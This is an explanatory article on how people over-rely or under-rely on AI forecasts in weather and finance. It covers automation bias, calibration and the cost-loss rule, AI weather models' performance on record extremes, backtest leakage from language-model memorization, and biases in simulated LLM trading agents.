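# Over-trust in AI forecasts in finance and weather, and the human oversight meant to prevent it

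## What does it mean to trust a forecast too much?

An AI forecast is a prediction that a machine-learning system produces, whether as a number, a probability, a map or a written judgement. Investors and banks use such forecasts to decide what to buy, sell and lend. Weather services use them to issue warnings, which help road crews decide whether to salt the roads and school heads decide whether to close. In many of these settings a person still makes the final decision and can make two kinds of error. Over-reliance means following a forecast when the available evidence gave good reason not to, or when a check would have revealed such a reason. Under-reliance means rejecting or discounting a forecast that is better than one's own judgement. A safeguard that makes people wary of bad forecasts can also make them wary of good ones.

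### Trust and reliance

Researchers distinguish trusting a forecast from relying on it, though people often say they "trust" a forecast when they mean that they acted on it. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as the attitude of expecting that a person or machine will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Reliance is behaviour, meaning what the person does with the output. Trust influences reliance but doesn't determine it. An operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on, or find that doing so takes more effort than it saves. Conversely, someone who thinks little of a system may have to rely on it anyway, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments.

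Both kinds of bad reliance are older than AI forecasting. Lee and See describe the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose automated navigation failed. The crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Lee and See also cite paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Earlier researchers called the first kind "misuse" and the second "disuse".

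People's trust in a forecast can change without a matching change in how much they rely on it, so a survey of trust may not show how they will act. In a small experiment for a master's thesis, *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, Short (2026) asked about 200 students to advise an imaginary school that was to close if six inches of snow or more fell. When the students saw the weather data behind a forecast, the trust they reported before deciding rose by roughly 0.4 points on a six-point scale, but how often they followed the forecast did not change significantly.

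### Automation bias and its two errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output instead of finding and weighing evidence oneself. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka divides the resulting mistakes into two types. An error of commission is following an automated instruction without checking it or despite contradictory information. For example, a crew might salt a warm road because the model showed ice, even with a working road sensor in plain view. An error of omission is failing to notice a problem because the automated aid did not flag it, as when a fund manager overlooks a company's worsening accounts because the model raised no alert.

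Skitka measured how often people miss events that an automated aid fails to announce and how often they follow its wrong instructions. In a simplified flight task, 80 students tracked a target, watched gauges and followed a map. Half had an aid that announced events and gave instructions. The experimenters warned this group that the aid could err and that the gauges and the map were always right. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave six wrong instructions. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and only one of them followed none.

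The aided group still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68. Removing the aid would have prevented one kind of mistake but caused more of another. The students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it actually announced 94%, but they still followed it into errors that a glance at the gauges would have prevented.

Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, found something similar among clinicians reading breast X-rays with a computer aid: automation bias alongside reported mistrust of the tool. They object to the word "over-reliance" because it suggests a complacent user, and some omission errors have nothing to do with complacency. A more sensitive tool usually raises more false alarms. Dismissing those takes time and attention, so the clinician searches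 the rest of the image less thoroughly and misses something, without having followed the tool's advice. The objection is fair, because a missed event shows that the person and the tool failed together, but it takes further evidence to show that the person relied on the tool too much.

### Why a wrong forecast proves little

One way to measure over-reliance is to count how often people followed the AI's advice when it was wrong. Raees and Papangelis call this the traditional view, and ten of their 22 experiments use it. Ten others include only cases where the person's first judgement differed from the AI's advice, and measure whether the person then switched to correct advice or rejected wrong advice. This is an improvement because it excludes cases where the advice changed nothing. If an investor and a model both expected a share to rise and it fell, it makes little sense to blame the investor's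 reliance on the model.

Researchers still need to know how things turned out, but an outcome alone can't show whether someone trusted a forecast too much. When a sound forecast gives an event an 80% chance, the event will fail to happen about one time in five. An investor who acts on a hundred such forecasts will be wrong about twenty times, and a researcher who scores by outcome will record twenty cases of over-reliance, even though the investor did nothing unreasonable. The fair test is whether acting on the forecast was reasonable given what the investor knew, or could have found out, before the event.

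*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) shows that scoring reliance by outcome can even lead to contradiction. Suppose people with an AI adviser do better than they would alone, but worse than the AI would alone. That pattern suggests they under-relied by turning down good advice. But when researchers in such studies sort the errors, they find that most come from people accepting wrong advice. They score this as over-reliance, so they judge the same people to have relied on the AI both too little and too much.

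Their remedy starts from the cases where the person and the AI disagree, and defines the level of reliance as the probability that the person then goes with the AI:

reliance level = Pr(final decision = AI advice | AI advice ≠ own judgement)

The next step is to work out the same figure for an ideal decision-maker who has the same information, draws the right conclusions from it and picks the option with the better expected payoff. A person who relies on the AI more than this over-relies, and one who relies on it less under-relies. How much the gap matters depends on how far it lowers the expected payoff. If the person and the AI are equally uninformed, any level of reliance does about equally badly, so the gap is harmless.

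A person can also follow the AI as often as an ideal decision-maker would, but on the wrong occasions. Guo and colleagues therefore split the lost payoff into the part caused by relying on the AI too much or too little and the part caused by failing to tell good advice from bad. They applied this to an earlier experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI help. The participants accepted the advice too often, but this caused very little of their loss. Most of it came from accepting advice on the wrong questions, so a general warning to trust the AI less would hardly have helped them.

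Matching reliance to a system's overall accuracy can lead to worse decisions than always following it. Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues, in *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making*, describe the widely accepted idea that if a system is accurate 80% of the time, people should rely on it in about 80% of cases. They object that the overall rate is not enough, since the user must know when to accept the advice. Suppose a user faces a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to close a school, and cannot tell the good forecasts from the bad. Following every forecast gives the right decision 80% of the time. Following a random 80% of them and doing the opposite on the rest gives the right decision only 68% of the time: 0.8 × 0.8 from following correct forecasts, plus 0.2 × 0.2 from rejecting wrong ones.

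When forecasts were 70% accurate, Short's students followed about 85% of them, which Short reads as far too much. But in this first experiment the weather data on the screen always agreed with the forecast, so it couldn't help the students spot a bad one. Errors occurred only near the six-inch line, and most forecasts there were also right, so the students' best policy was to follow every forecast. When forecasts were 90% accurate, the students followed about 90% of them and were significantly less accurate than the forecasts alone. Given what they could know, they relied on the forecasts too little. In a second experiment, Short made the weather data match the snow that actually fell, so a careful reader could catch a bad forecast in advance. Students who followed a bad forecast in this experiment did over-rely on it, because the evidence against it was on the screen.

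### Calibration and the cost-loss rule

In forecasting, calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time. Checking this takes a record of many days. Lee and See use the same word to describe the user of a system, meaning the match between that person's trust and the system's capabilities.

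How much calibration matters depends on the decision. Meteorologists have long analysed this with the cost-loss rule. Protection costs C. If the event comes and nobody has protected against it, the loss is L. Suppose that salting a stretch of road costs 1,000 and ice on an unsalted road does damage of 5,000:

| | Ice forms | No ice |
|---|---|---|
| Salt the road | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Leave it | 5,000 | 0 |

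Salting costs 1,000 (C) whatever happens. Leaving the road unsalted costs, on average, the probability of ice (p) times 5,000 (L). Salting is therefore cheaper when p × L is greater than C, so the threshold for p is C/L, which here is 1,000/5,000, or 20%. Palmer and Richardson give the same rule in *Decisions, decisions…!* for users of ensemble forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. An ensemble is a set of many forecasts for the same time, run with small differences. Under this rule, if protection costs a tenth of the loss, the user should act once the forecast probability passes 10%.

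A crew that salts when a well-calibrated forecast gives a 30% chance of ice will find no ice on seven nights out of ten, but it will have been right to salt on all ten. Roulston and Smith, in *The boy who cried wolf*, apply the same table to the fable. Villagers who run up the hill incur C whether or not there is a wolf, while villagers who stay at home lose L if there is one. Roulston and Smith suggest that the boy's mistake may have been to overestimate how rational the villagers were. If losing sheep is much worse than running up the hill, the villagers should keep responding even after several false alarms.

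If the forecast is badly calibrated, ice might form on only 10% of the nights for which it gives a 30% chance. The crew salts because 30% is above the 20% threshold, spending 1,000 to avoid an expected loss of 500. Over a hundred such nights, it spends 100,000 on salt, when leaving the road alone would have cost about 50,000. If the forecast instead gives 10% and the true frequency is 30%, the crew saves 1,000 on salt but takes on an expected loss of 1,500, so the net loss is again 500 a night. A forecast of 60% with a true frequency of 40% does no harm here, because both figures are above 20% and the crew salts either way.

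Whether the crew over-relied on the inflated 30% depends on its records. CAWCR, an Australian centre for weather and climate research, notes that in practice a user would choose the decision threshold based on the forecast's past performance. A crew with no such history has used a bad forecast sensibly. It is over-relying on the forecast if it keeps salting even though its log shows that "30%" has meant 10% for two winters. The rule assumes that salting prevents all of the damage and that the crew cares only about average cost. A road authority that is especially anxious to avoid even one fatal crash may reasonably salt when the forecast is below 20%.

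The rule also needs a probability, and some systems give only a warning. Mikhaylova and colleagues describe over-reliance as basing a decision solely on the system's suggestion and ignoring other relevant information, above all how common the event is to begin with. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, puts the two together. Suppose a system issues warnings on 90% of icy nights and also, falsely, on 10% of ice-free ones. In midwinter, when ice forms on 5% of nights, the chance of ice after a warning is

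(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 32%

and the crew should salt. In early autumn, when ice forms on 1% of nights, the same calculation gives about 8%, and the crew should leave the road alone. A crew that takes "catches 90% of icy nights" to mean "90% chance of ice" will salt both times. Its mistake is visible in the reasoning, before anyone knows whether ice formed, which makes this a useful way to judge reliance on forecasts whose outcomes arrive years later or never.

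### Weight of advice

Many financial forecasts are numbers, and people seldom accept or reject a number outright. They move towards it. The usual measure of how far is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose an analyst expects a share price of 100 in three months. An AI forecast puts it at 120, and the analyst settles on 115. The weight of advice is (115 − 100)/(120 − 100) = 0.75. A value of 0 means the analyst ignored the forecast, 0.5 means they moved halfway towards it, and 1 means they adopted it. When the forecast equals the first estimate, the formula divides by zero, so those cases are excluded.

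Whether a weight of 0.75 on the model's forecast is too much depends on how accurate the model is compared with the analyst. If neither's estimates are consistently too high or too low, and their errors are independent, the weight on the model that minimizes the average squared error is the analyst's squared typical error divided by the sum of the two squared errors. With a typical error of 20 for the analyst and 10 for the model, the best weight is 400/500, or 0.8, so the analyst who moved three-quarters of the way toward the model should have moved slightly further. The best weight is 0.5 if the two are equally accurate, and 0.2 if their typical errors are swapped. A high weight is therefore a mistake only when the model isn't sufficiently more accurate than the user to justify it. When both work from the same data and tend to make the same mistakes, the more accurate one deserves even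 more weight.

The measure also requires the person to make a first estimate before seeing the advice. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed collected such an estimate, and the same number relied on novices. An analyst at work who opens the model's forecast before forming a view has no first estimate, so nobody can compute the weight.

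## How are AI forecasts made, and where do they fail?

### From observations to a salted road

A weather forecast begins with observations from ground stations, balloons, aircraft and satellites. These leave large gaps and contain errors, so a weather service combines them with its most recent short forecast to estimate the state of the whole atmosphere at one moment. Meteorologists call this step data assimilation, and the next forecast starts from this estimate. Dueben, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning is revolutionizing weather forecasting*, note that current AI systems still largely depend on physics-based systems for their starting state and for the past weather they learn from. Much of that past weather comes from ERA5, an archive of several decades of global weather that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) reconstructed using one fixed system.

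In March 2026 the German weather service, Deutscher Wetterdienst (DWD), put an AI weather model called AICON into full operation. AICON takes the state of the atmosphere now and three hours ago and predicts its state three hours from now. It then uses each prediction as input for the next three-hour step. Göcke, Jacob and colleagues (*AICON*, 2026) evaluate forecasts up to 180 hours ahead, which take sixty steps. McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues (*WP-MIP*, 2026) describe two similar models, ECMWF's AIFS and one from the US agency NOAA, which move forward six hours at a time. Developers trained both models first on ERA5 and then on ECMWF's operational data, which NOAA supplemented with its own.

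All three models learned by minimizing squared error, which pushes their forecasts towards the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose a storm is equally likely to take either of two paths, one bringing a town a wind of 30 metres per second and the other a wind of 10. A forecast of 20 has an average squared error of 100, while a forecast of 30 has an average of 200. Training therefore pushes the model towards 20, even though neither path would bring that wind. An ensemble avoids this problem because some of its forecasts follow one path and some the other.

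DWD's forecasters view AICON's output in the same software as that of other models, including ICON, the service's physics-based model. DWD now bases its weather warnings partly on AICON. A road manager then reads the warning or forecast and decides whether to send out salt trucks.

People can change the result at several points in this chain. Developers choose the archive and the kind of error to minimize, forecasters can reject the guidance, and the road manager can check a road sensor. Nobody intervenes while the model is running. Comparing models is a weaker check than it looks because AICON starts from ICON's estimate of the atmosphere and was trained on an archive that ICON produced, so a bad starting state can lead both models to the same wrong answer.

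### Accuracy on ordinary days

Eleven institutions contributed ten-day forecasts, with 122 starting dates in 2024, to a comparison that McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues describe. An early analysis measured the forecasts' errors in temperature about five and a half kilometres up. ECMWF's model had the smallest typical error among the physics-based models. The AI models from Canada, Japan and NOAA, which all build on a design published in 2023, came close to it, and ECMWF's own AI model did better still. AI models produce such forecasts with a small fraction of the computing that physics-based models need.

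The China Meteorological Administration's AI model had the smallest errors beyond day seven, but it achieved this by blurring its forecasts. They had lost energy even in wind patterns some 8,000 kilometres across and resembled the average of an ensemble of forecasts. Every AI model in the comparison had too little energy in its winds at scales below about 2,000 kilometres. Blurring improves the score because a forecast that puts a storm slightly in the wrong place is penalised twice, once for predicting a storm where none occurred and again for missing the actual storm.

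DWD trained AICON on single three-hour steps to keep more of this detail, accepting that errors would grow faster. Göcke and colleagues checked a year of its forecasts against observations and found that it predicted most surface conditions better than ICON in the first few days, especially in summer. However, it had trouble with surface pressure beyond about day two, and at longer range it produced unrealistically heavy rain at isolated points along coasts. DWD's forecasters compared the models almost daily before AICON became fully operational and found them very similar in quality for Germany and central Europe up to three days ahead.

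AICON's successive forecasts for the same day also reversed course less than ICON's did. Göcke and colleagues suggest that forecasters may find consistent forecasts more trustworthy and useful for decisions. But a model that smooths away uncertain detail has less to revise from one run to the next, so its forecasts can be consistent even when they are wrong.

Average error over the whole globe is also a poor measure of how well a model forecasts the most harmful weather. McGovern, Mandelbaum and colleagues (2026) object in *Extreme Weather Bench* that the usual scores reward smooth forecasts and are often calculated for conditions several kilometres above the ground. They propose a benchmark built around particular hazards. For a heatwave, it includes the error in the daily minimum temperature, because more people may die when the nights stay hot.

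### Record heat, cold and wind

In a 2026 study in *Science Advances*, Zhang and colleagues compared forecasts of record-breaking heat, cold and wind from AI models with those from HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physics-based forecast. They scored forecasts only where a record had occurred. They concluded that AI models underestimate both how often records occur and how extreme they are, and that HRES does better.

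In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how far this conclusion depends on the scoring. They compared HRES with three AI models on forecasts one to ten days ahead from 708 starting times in 2022, a year outside the AI models' training data. As in the earlier study, they counted as a record any value beyond the 1979–2017 extreme in ERA5 for that place and month. In the table, the miss rate is the share of actual records that a model failed to forecast, and the false alarm ratio is the share of the records it forecast that did not occur. The figures cover land outside Antarctica.

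| Miss rate / false alarm ratio | Record heat | Record cold | Record wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics-based) | 47% / 65% | 49% / 46% | 62% / 62% |
| Pangu-Weather (AI) | 82% / 50% | 94% / 43% | 96% / 76% |
| GraphCast (AI) | 70% / 50% | 70% / 37% | 91% / 68% |
| Aurora (AI) | 73% / 29% | 65% / 22% | 90% / 36% |

HRES missed the fewest records of every kind, but it forecast about one and a half times as many heat records as occurred, and nearly two-thirds of those forecasts were false alarms. Biegert and colleagues reproduced the main result of the *Science Advances* study when they scored only the places where a record occurred, which ignores these false alarms. When they used a score that penalizes false alarms more heavily than comparable misses, HRES did considerably worse than all three AI models at longer range.

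Which model is more useful depends on how the cost of protection compares with the loss it would prevent. For every 100 heat records that occurred, HRES forecast about 152 and missed 47, while Aurora forecast 38 and missed 73. Under the cost-loss rule, if a city pays C to protect itself each time the model forecasts a record and loses L each time a record catches it unprotected, its total cost is 152C + 47L with HRES and 38C + 73L with Aurora. HRES is cheaper when C is less than about 23% of L. The city should therefore use HRES if protection means opening cooling centres at a tenth of the cost of the harm they prevent, but Aurora if it means closing factories at half the cost of the harm.

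Biegert and colleagues also separated how much a forecast reveals about the coming weather from its calibration, or how well its numbers match what happens. The four models were broadly similar in how much they revealed, though Pangu-Weather was consistently the weakest. They differed mostly in calibration. A weather service with a long enough record can correct calibration errors, such as regularly forecasting too little heat. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) applied statistical corrections of this kind to HRES, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and another AI model, FuXi. After correction, the AI forecasts were generally more informative than HRES.

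Newer AI ensembles have done better on heat without such a correction. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two of them, WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, using forecasts for 2022 made up to five days ahead. Depending on how far ahead the forecasts looked, 39–45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in ECMWF's ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for GenCast. When London broke its record on 19 July 2022, the temperature was above all of ECMWF's forecasts even 12 hours ahead, while the AI ensembles gave substantial probability to values near it.

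Part of the AI models' lead over ECMWF's ensemble came from flaws that weather services already know how to reduce. When Wessel and colleagues applied a standard statistical correction to ECMWF's ensemble, the share of records that exceeded every forecast fell to 9–16%, about the same as for the AI models. The AI ensembles still gave better probabilities. On a standard score for forecasting whether a record would occur three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 did 24% better than ECMWF's uncorrected ensemble, while the corrected ensemble did 14% better than the uncorrected one.

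The results also depend on which data on past weather researchers treat as the truth. Wessel and colleagues mainly used ECMWF's operational estimates, which contain 795,818 record-heat cases for 2022. ERA5 contains 622,799, and only 317,268 appear in both. Against ERA5, the AI models lost much of their lead, and ECMWF's ensemble better predicted whether a record would occur at some forecast times. Against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, the AI models again did better, though by less than in the main results. WeatherNext 2 was 10% better than ECMWF's ensemble at three days and 19% better at three and a half days. The earlier finding that AI models are worse at record heat therefore doesn't extend to these ensembles, but the evidence for their advantage covers only one variable in one year.

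### Storms outside the training data

Temperature is one of the easier tests of extremes, because it varies smoothly and a single year supplies many records. Violent storms are rarer. In a 2025 paper in *PNAS*, Sun and colleagues trained one version of FourCastNet, an AI weather model, on their full archive and another after removing every tropical cyclone of category 3 to 5. Both were about equally accurate on global weather, but the second could not accurately forecast category 5 storms. Versions trained without strong storms in just one ocean basin kept some skill there, which suggests that the model could learn from storms in other basins.

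The experiment is strong evidence that good performance on everyday weather can hide a serious weakness. But it covers only one relatively early AI model, and real training archives do contain strong storms, so it applies most clearly to storms more intense than any in the archive.

Even a model in daily operation can forecast strong storms poorly. Göcke and colleagues examined AICON's forecasts of Typhoon Sinlaku, a category 5 storm in April 2026. In forecasts started on 9 and 10 April, when the storm was still relatively weak, AICON predicted its track better than ICON did. The storm then intensified rapidly, and in the forecast started on 12 April, AICON's track fell partly outside the range of ICON's ensemble. ICON predicted too weak a storm, and AICON predicted an even weaker one. DWD's forecasters also noticed that AICON tended to underestimate strong winds. A forecaster who knows this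 can allow for it, but someone who sees only the forecast wind speed can't.

A snowstorm in New York in February 2026 is a less clear example. Simon (2026), in *AI and weather forecasts*, a short piece for the radio station WAMC, reports that the storm left 20 inches of snow in Central Park. He writes that NOAA's physics-based model predicted heavy snow several days ahead, while AI models were "less certain". He doesn't name the AI models or give their forecasts, so readers can't tell whether the models failed or gave a reasonable probability of a storm that was still in doubt, and even a clear failure would be only one case.

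Some weather services are trying to combine the strengths of AI and physics-based models. In the hybrid models that McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues compared, an AI forecast steers the largest weather patterns, more than about 2,000 kilometres across, and a physics-based model computes the smaller ones. The Canadian and British hybrids had typical errors close to those of ECMWF's physics-based model and kept much more realistic small-scale detail than the AI forecasts that guided them. The researchers have not yet established how well these hybrids forecast extremes.

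### From an earnings call to a trade

A financial forecast can start from prices, company accounts, news or the transcript of an earnings call. A statistical model might turn past figures into an expected return or a probability of default. A forecasting agent can collect information itself and write a judgement. An analyst or an investing app then presents the result as a forecast, a score or a recommendation, and somebody decides whether to trade.

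In *Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth*, Cao, Jiang and Xu (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, each company's latest earnings-call transcript and asked it to score business sentiment from −1 to 1. They ranked the companies by score and measured the return from buying the top fifth and selling the bottom fifth. An analyst who received such a score could read the transcript, look for news published after the call, or decline to trade. A user of an app that displays only "buy" has much less to check.

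If an AI agent both makes the forecast and places the trade, a forecasting error can become a loss before anyone sees it. People then have to set rules in advance, for example on how much the agent may spend, whether it may borrow, and which trades need approval. *Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) studied such agents in a simulated market. Each agent received past prices and its own account balance, wrote down its plans, forecast the price over several horizons and submitted orders. The agents could not borrow, or sell shares they didn't own. Their trades followed their forecasts closely, whereas earlier research had found only a weak link between human investors' forecasts and trades. Economists often attribute that weak link to inertia, inattention and trading costs. These frictions can lose investors money when a forecast is good, but they also delay losses when it is wrong.

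Trading also changes what the agent is trying to forecast. A large purchase can raise a share's price, whereas salting a road doesn't change the night's temperature. If many agents forecast a rise and buy, their orders help cause it. Their forecasts then look accurate for a while, even if the company is worth no more than before.

### How a backtest can contain the answers

The usual way to judge a trading method is a backtest, in which a researcher applies it to past data and measures what it would have earned. With a language model, the test can go wrong as follows:

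1. The developer trains the model on text published up to a certain date, the training cut-off. That text includes news and commentary about how companies and their shares performed.
2. A researcher picks an earlier date, gives the model only the documents available then, and asks what will happen next.
3. The documents contain no answer, but the model's training may have linked that company and period with what followed.
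4. The model draws on that link, and the researcher counts the correct answer as a successful forecast.
5. An investor uses the model on next month's prices, for which no such link exists, and the apparent skill disappears.

Remembering even some past outcomes can make a poor forecasting model look excellent in a backtest. Suppose a model has memorized the outcome in 20% of past cases and correctly predicts the direction of a share price 52% of the time in the rest. Its backtest will show 0.20 × 100% + 0.80 × 52%, or about 62% correct. In real use it will be right 52% of the time, and trading costs could easily wipe out any profit.

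*The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) found that language models could recall exact values of some economic and financial data from before their training cut-off. A correct answer about that period might therefore come from skill or from memory, and accuracy scores cannot distinguish the two. Telling the models to use only information available at the time did not solve the problem. Removing names from the text is also unreliable, because the models could often identify them from small clues that remained.

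Cao and colleagues show that leakage can occur even when nobody asks the model for a forecast. They ran their sentiment test on S&P 500 companies from January 2022 to December 2024, using two nearly identical prompts. One included an extra sentence about the score's later use in predicting the share's monthly return. Before GPT-4o-mini's training cut-off in October 2023, scores from that prompt produced substantially larger trading returns than scores from the other. After the cut-off, the advantage disappeared.

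The comparison is convincing because both prompts used the same transcripts in the same months, so a change in market conditions alone cannot easily explain why one prompt did better only before the cut-off. However, it covers only one small model and 15 months of data after the cut-off. It also doesn't show that the model recalled particular share prices, because mentioning returns may instead have led it to give more weight to phrases that its training had linked with later gains. Either way, the backtest would have misled an investor about future performance.

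Testing only on events after the training cut-off removes this source of error, provided the researcher has the right date and controls what else the model can read. A forecasting agent with web access needs further checks, because a search today for an event last year may return articles that report the result. Live forecasting tournaments avoid the problem by collecting forecasts before the outcomes exist. They count only forecasts submitted in time, so developers can't afterwards choose the version that would have won.

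### Systematic errors in language-model forecasts

Even with clean data, a model's forecasting method can be wrong. One common human error is to expect recent movements to last longer than they do. Suppose sales normally average 100, and half of any departure from that average disappears each month. If sales reach 120, the best forecast for next month is 110. A forecaster who expects nine-tenths of the departure to remain will forecast 118.

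*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on a task of this kind. Smaller models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, expected departures to last too long, as people do. Larger models came closer to the correct answer. On ten other questions about probability and belief, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash five and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro two. Telling the models to think like a rational investor helped only modestly. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the scores are out of date, but the pattern suggested that errors of belief would shrink as models improved.

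Ouyang and Sui ran a market experiment with fourteen leading language models. In most of the markets, 20 copies of the same model traded with one another. Each share paid an average dividend of 0.7 per round and cash earned 5% interest, so a share was worth 0.7/0.05, or 14, throughout. Although the agents were given the odds of each dividend, they based their price forecasts too heavily on recent returns. They also tended to sell shares that had gained value and keep those that had lost it. In some markets a bubble formed, with prices above what the shares were worth.

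An agent's forecast that a rising price will keep rising can be rational if the other agents are also likely to buy after a rise. During bubbles, the agents wrote of following the trend and of riding the bubble. The danger is that an agent can correctly forecast the next round's price while prices move further from what the share is worth, and each correct forecast is then a reason to trust the next. Ouyang and Sui reduced the bubbles with instructions that discouraged such habits and enlarged them with instructions that encouraged such habits. An agent's record therefore depends on its instructions as well as its model, and a small change to either may make that record a poor guide to its future forecasts.

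### Why an average hides unfamiliar conditions

Rare events barely affect an average. Two hypothetical weather models each give the right warning on 940 of 990 ordinary days. On ten days of record weather, one is right eight times and the other twice. Their overall accuracy is 94.8% and 94.2%, so they look almost the same to a user, although the second is usually wrong when a warning matters most. A trading model with years of small gains can have the same weakness if its record doesn't include a market crash.

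Separating unusual conditions from ordinary ones helps only if the record contains enough unusual ones. Researchers in both fields need test data from outside the training period, which usually leaves them with a short record. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues chose 2024 partly because many AI weather models had trained on data up to 2022, but they acknowledge that one year contains few extreme events. The 15 months after GPT-4o-mini's cut-off were mostly good for US shares, so they provide little evidence of how its scores would perform in a crash. Extending either test into earlier years would add storms and crashes, but the model may already have learned from those years.

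## Why do people rely on a forecast more than it deserves?

Four explanations for over-reliance come up repeatedly: checking takes effort, the system has done well so far, its output looks authoritative, and it seems to share responsibility for the result. Experiments support some of these better than others. Other experiments show the opposite error, under-reliance.

### The effort of checking

Accepting a forecast may take one click, while questioning it may mean opening another data source, working out an alternative and explaining the change. Mikhaylova and colleagues recount that researchers coined the term "automation bias" while studying pilots who relied too heavily on flight management systems, and saw the bias as a mental shortcut.

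In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of effort in a randomised experiment with 2,784 people recruited online. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse-gas figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and judged whether the figure was correct. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves, so they controlled which ones were wrong. Some participants only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while others also had to type in the right one.

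Having to type in the right figure made participants reject fewer suggestions, both wrong and correct ones. These participants were slightly more accurate than the others, at 68% against 66%, but the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics and the time they took. A weather service that makes its forecasters justify every override in writing should therefore expect fewer overrides, but this experiment is not evidence that its forecasts would get worse. Both groups also had to do the same work to find an error, so the experiment tested only the effect of extra work to correct one.

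Lack of effort doesn't explain all the mistakes. Offering some participants a bonus for being among the most accurate tenth made no meaningful difference, though the bonus was only £0.75. Participants caught 82% of the errors involving wrong digits and about 77% of those where the figure came from the wrong cell of the table, but only 31% of those they needed to understand the reporting rules to recognise. An investor who doesn't know enough accounting to see why a forecast is wrong may accept it even after checking it carefully.

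Beck and colleagues also had answers to a survey about AI that 1,230 of the participants had taken a week earlier. Those who viewed AI more favourably accepted more wrong suggestions and were less accurate. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so something else about these people may explain the difference. The sceptics also had an advantage because four of the seven scored suggestions were wrong. Suppose a sceptic is 10 percentage points better than an enthusiast at rejecting wrong suggestions and 10 points worse at accepting correct ones. With four of seven suggestions wrong, the sceptic is more accurate by about 1.4 points. If only one in twenty were wrong, the sceptic would be less accurate by 9 points.

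People may also check less in experiments than they do at work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of. Studies of experts doing tasks like those in their own jobs found much weaker bias or none, which suggests that many participants in the other studies had little reason to check.

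### A good early record

Beck and colleagues also tested whether first impressions matter. They made the first three suggestions either all correct or all wrong, which had no clear effect on how participants judged the next seven. However, the researchers do not mention giving feedback after each table, so participants would have known about the early errors only if they spotted them, and three cases are a very short record. An earlier experiment by Nourani and colleagues, which Beck and colleagues cite, found that people who saw a system's strengths before its weaknesses relied on it more and made more errors.

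Outside the laboratory, a forecast can go months without a bad failure, and that record can mislead even someone who reads it carefully. Suppose a road-ice forecast fails badly on 1% of nights, independently of other nights. The chance of 100 nights without a bad failure is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If 1,000 road crews in different regions each use such a forecast for a 100-night winter, about 370 of them will form their habits without ever seeing it fail badly. A winter without a bad failure gives a crew fairly good evidence that the failure rate is below 3%, because at 3% the chance of such a winter would be only about 5%, but it gives them little evidence that the rate is below 1%.

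Experience can also mislead crews into thinking that worthwhile checks are a waste of money. Suppose a crew can catch every bad failure by spending 5 each night to look at a road sensor, and each failure it misses costs 5,000. Over 100 nights, the checks cost 500 and prevent one failure on average, so they save ten times what they cost. But 37% of crews will spend the 500 and catch nothing. A crew that judges only by its own winter will then stop checking and rely too much on the forecast.

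The 37% is probably too low for real forecasts, because failures tend to cluster in unfamiliar conditions. A forecast might fail on 10% of nights in one winter out of ten and never fail in the other nine. Its average failure rate would still be 1%, but the chance of a winter without failures would be about 90%. Most crews would see no bad failure for years and then about ten in one winter.

### Fluent and precise output

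A share-price forecast of 103.47 looks more carefully worked out than "about 100", even if both come from a model with a typical error of 20. People may take the decimals, or a smoothly written explanation, as a sign of accuracy.

The best available test of how presentation affects reliance varied only the label on the advice. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked 202 people to estimate a man's weight from a photograph. They then gave everyone the same advice, 163 pounds, and a chance to revise the estimate. They told some participants that the advice came from an algorithm and others that it came from people in an earlier study. Both descriptions were true, because the "algorithm" averaged people's estimates. The average weight of advice was 0.45 with the algorithm label and 0.30 with the human one. The algorithm label also made participants more confident in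 their revised estimates.

The label increased participants' reliance on the advice but did not cause over-reliance. The man weighed 164 pounds, so participants in both groups would have been more accurate if they had moved their estimates almost all the way to the advice.

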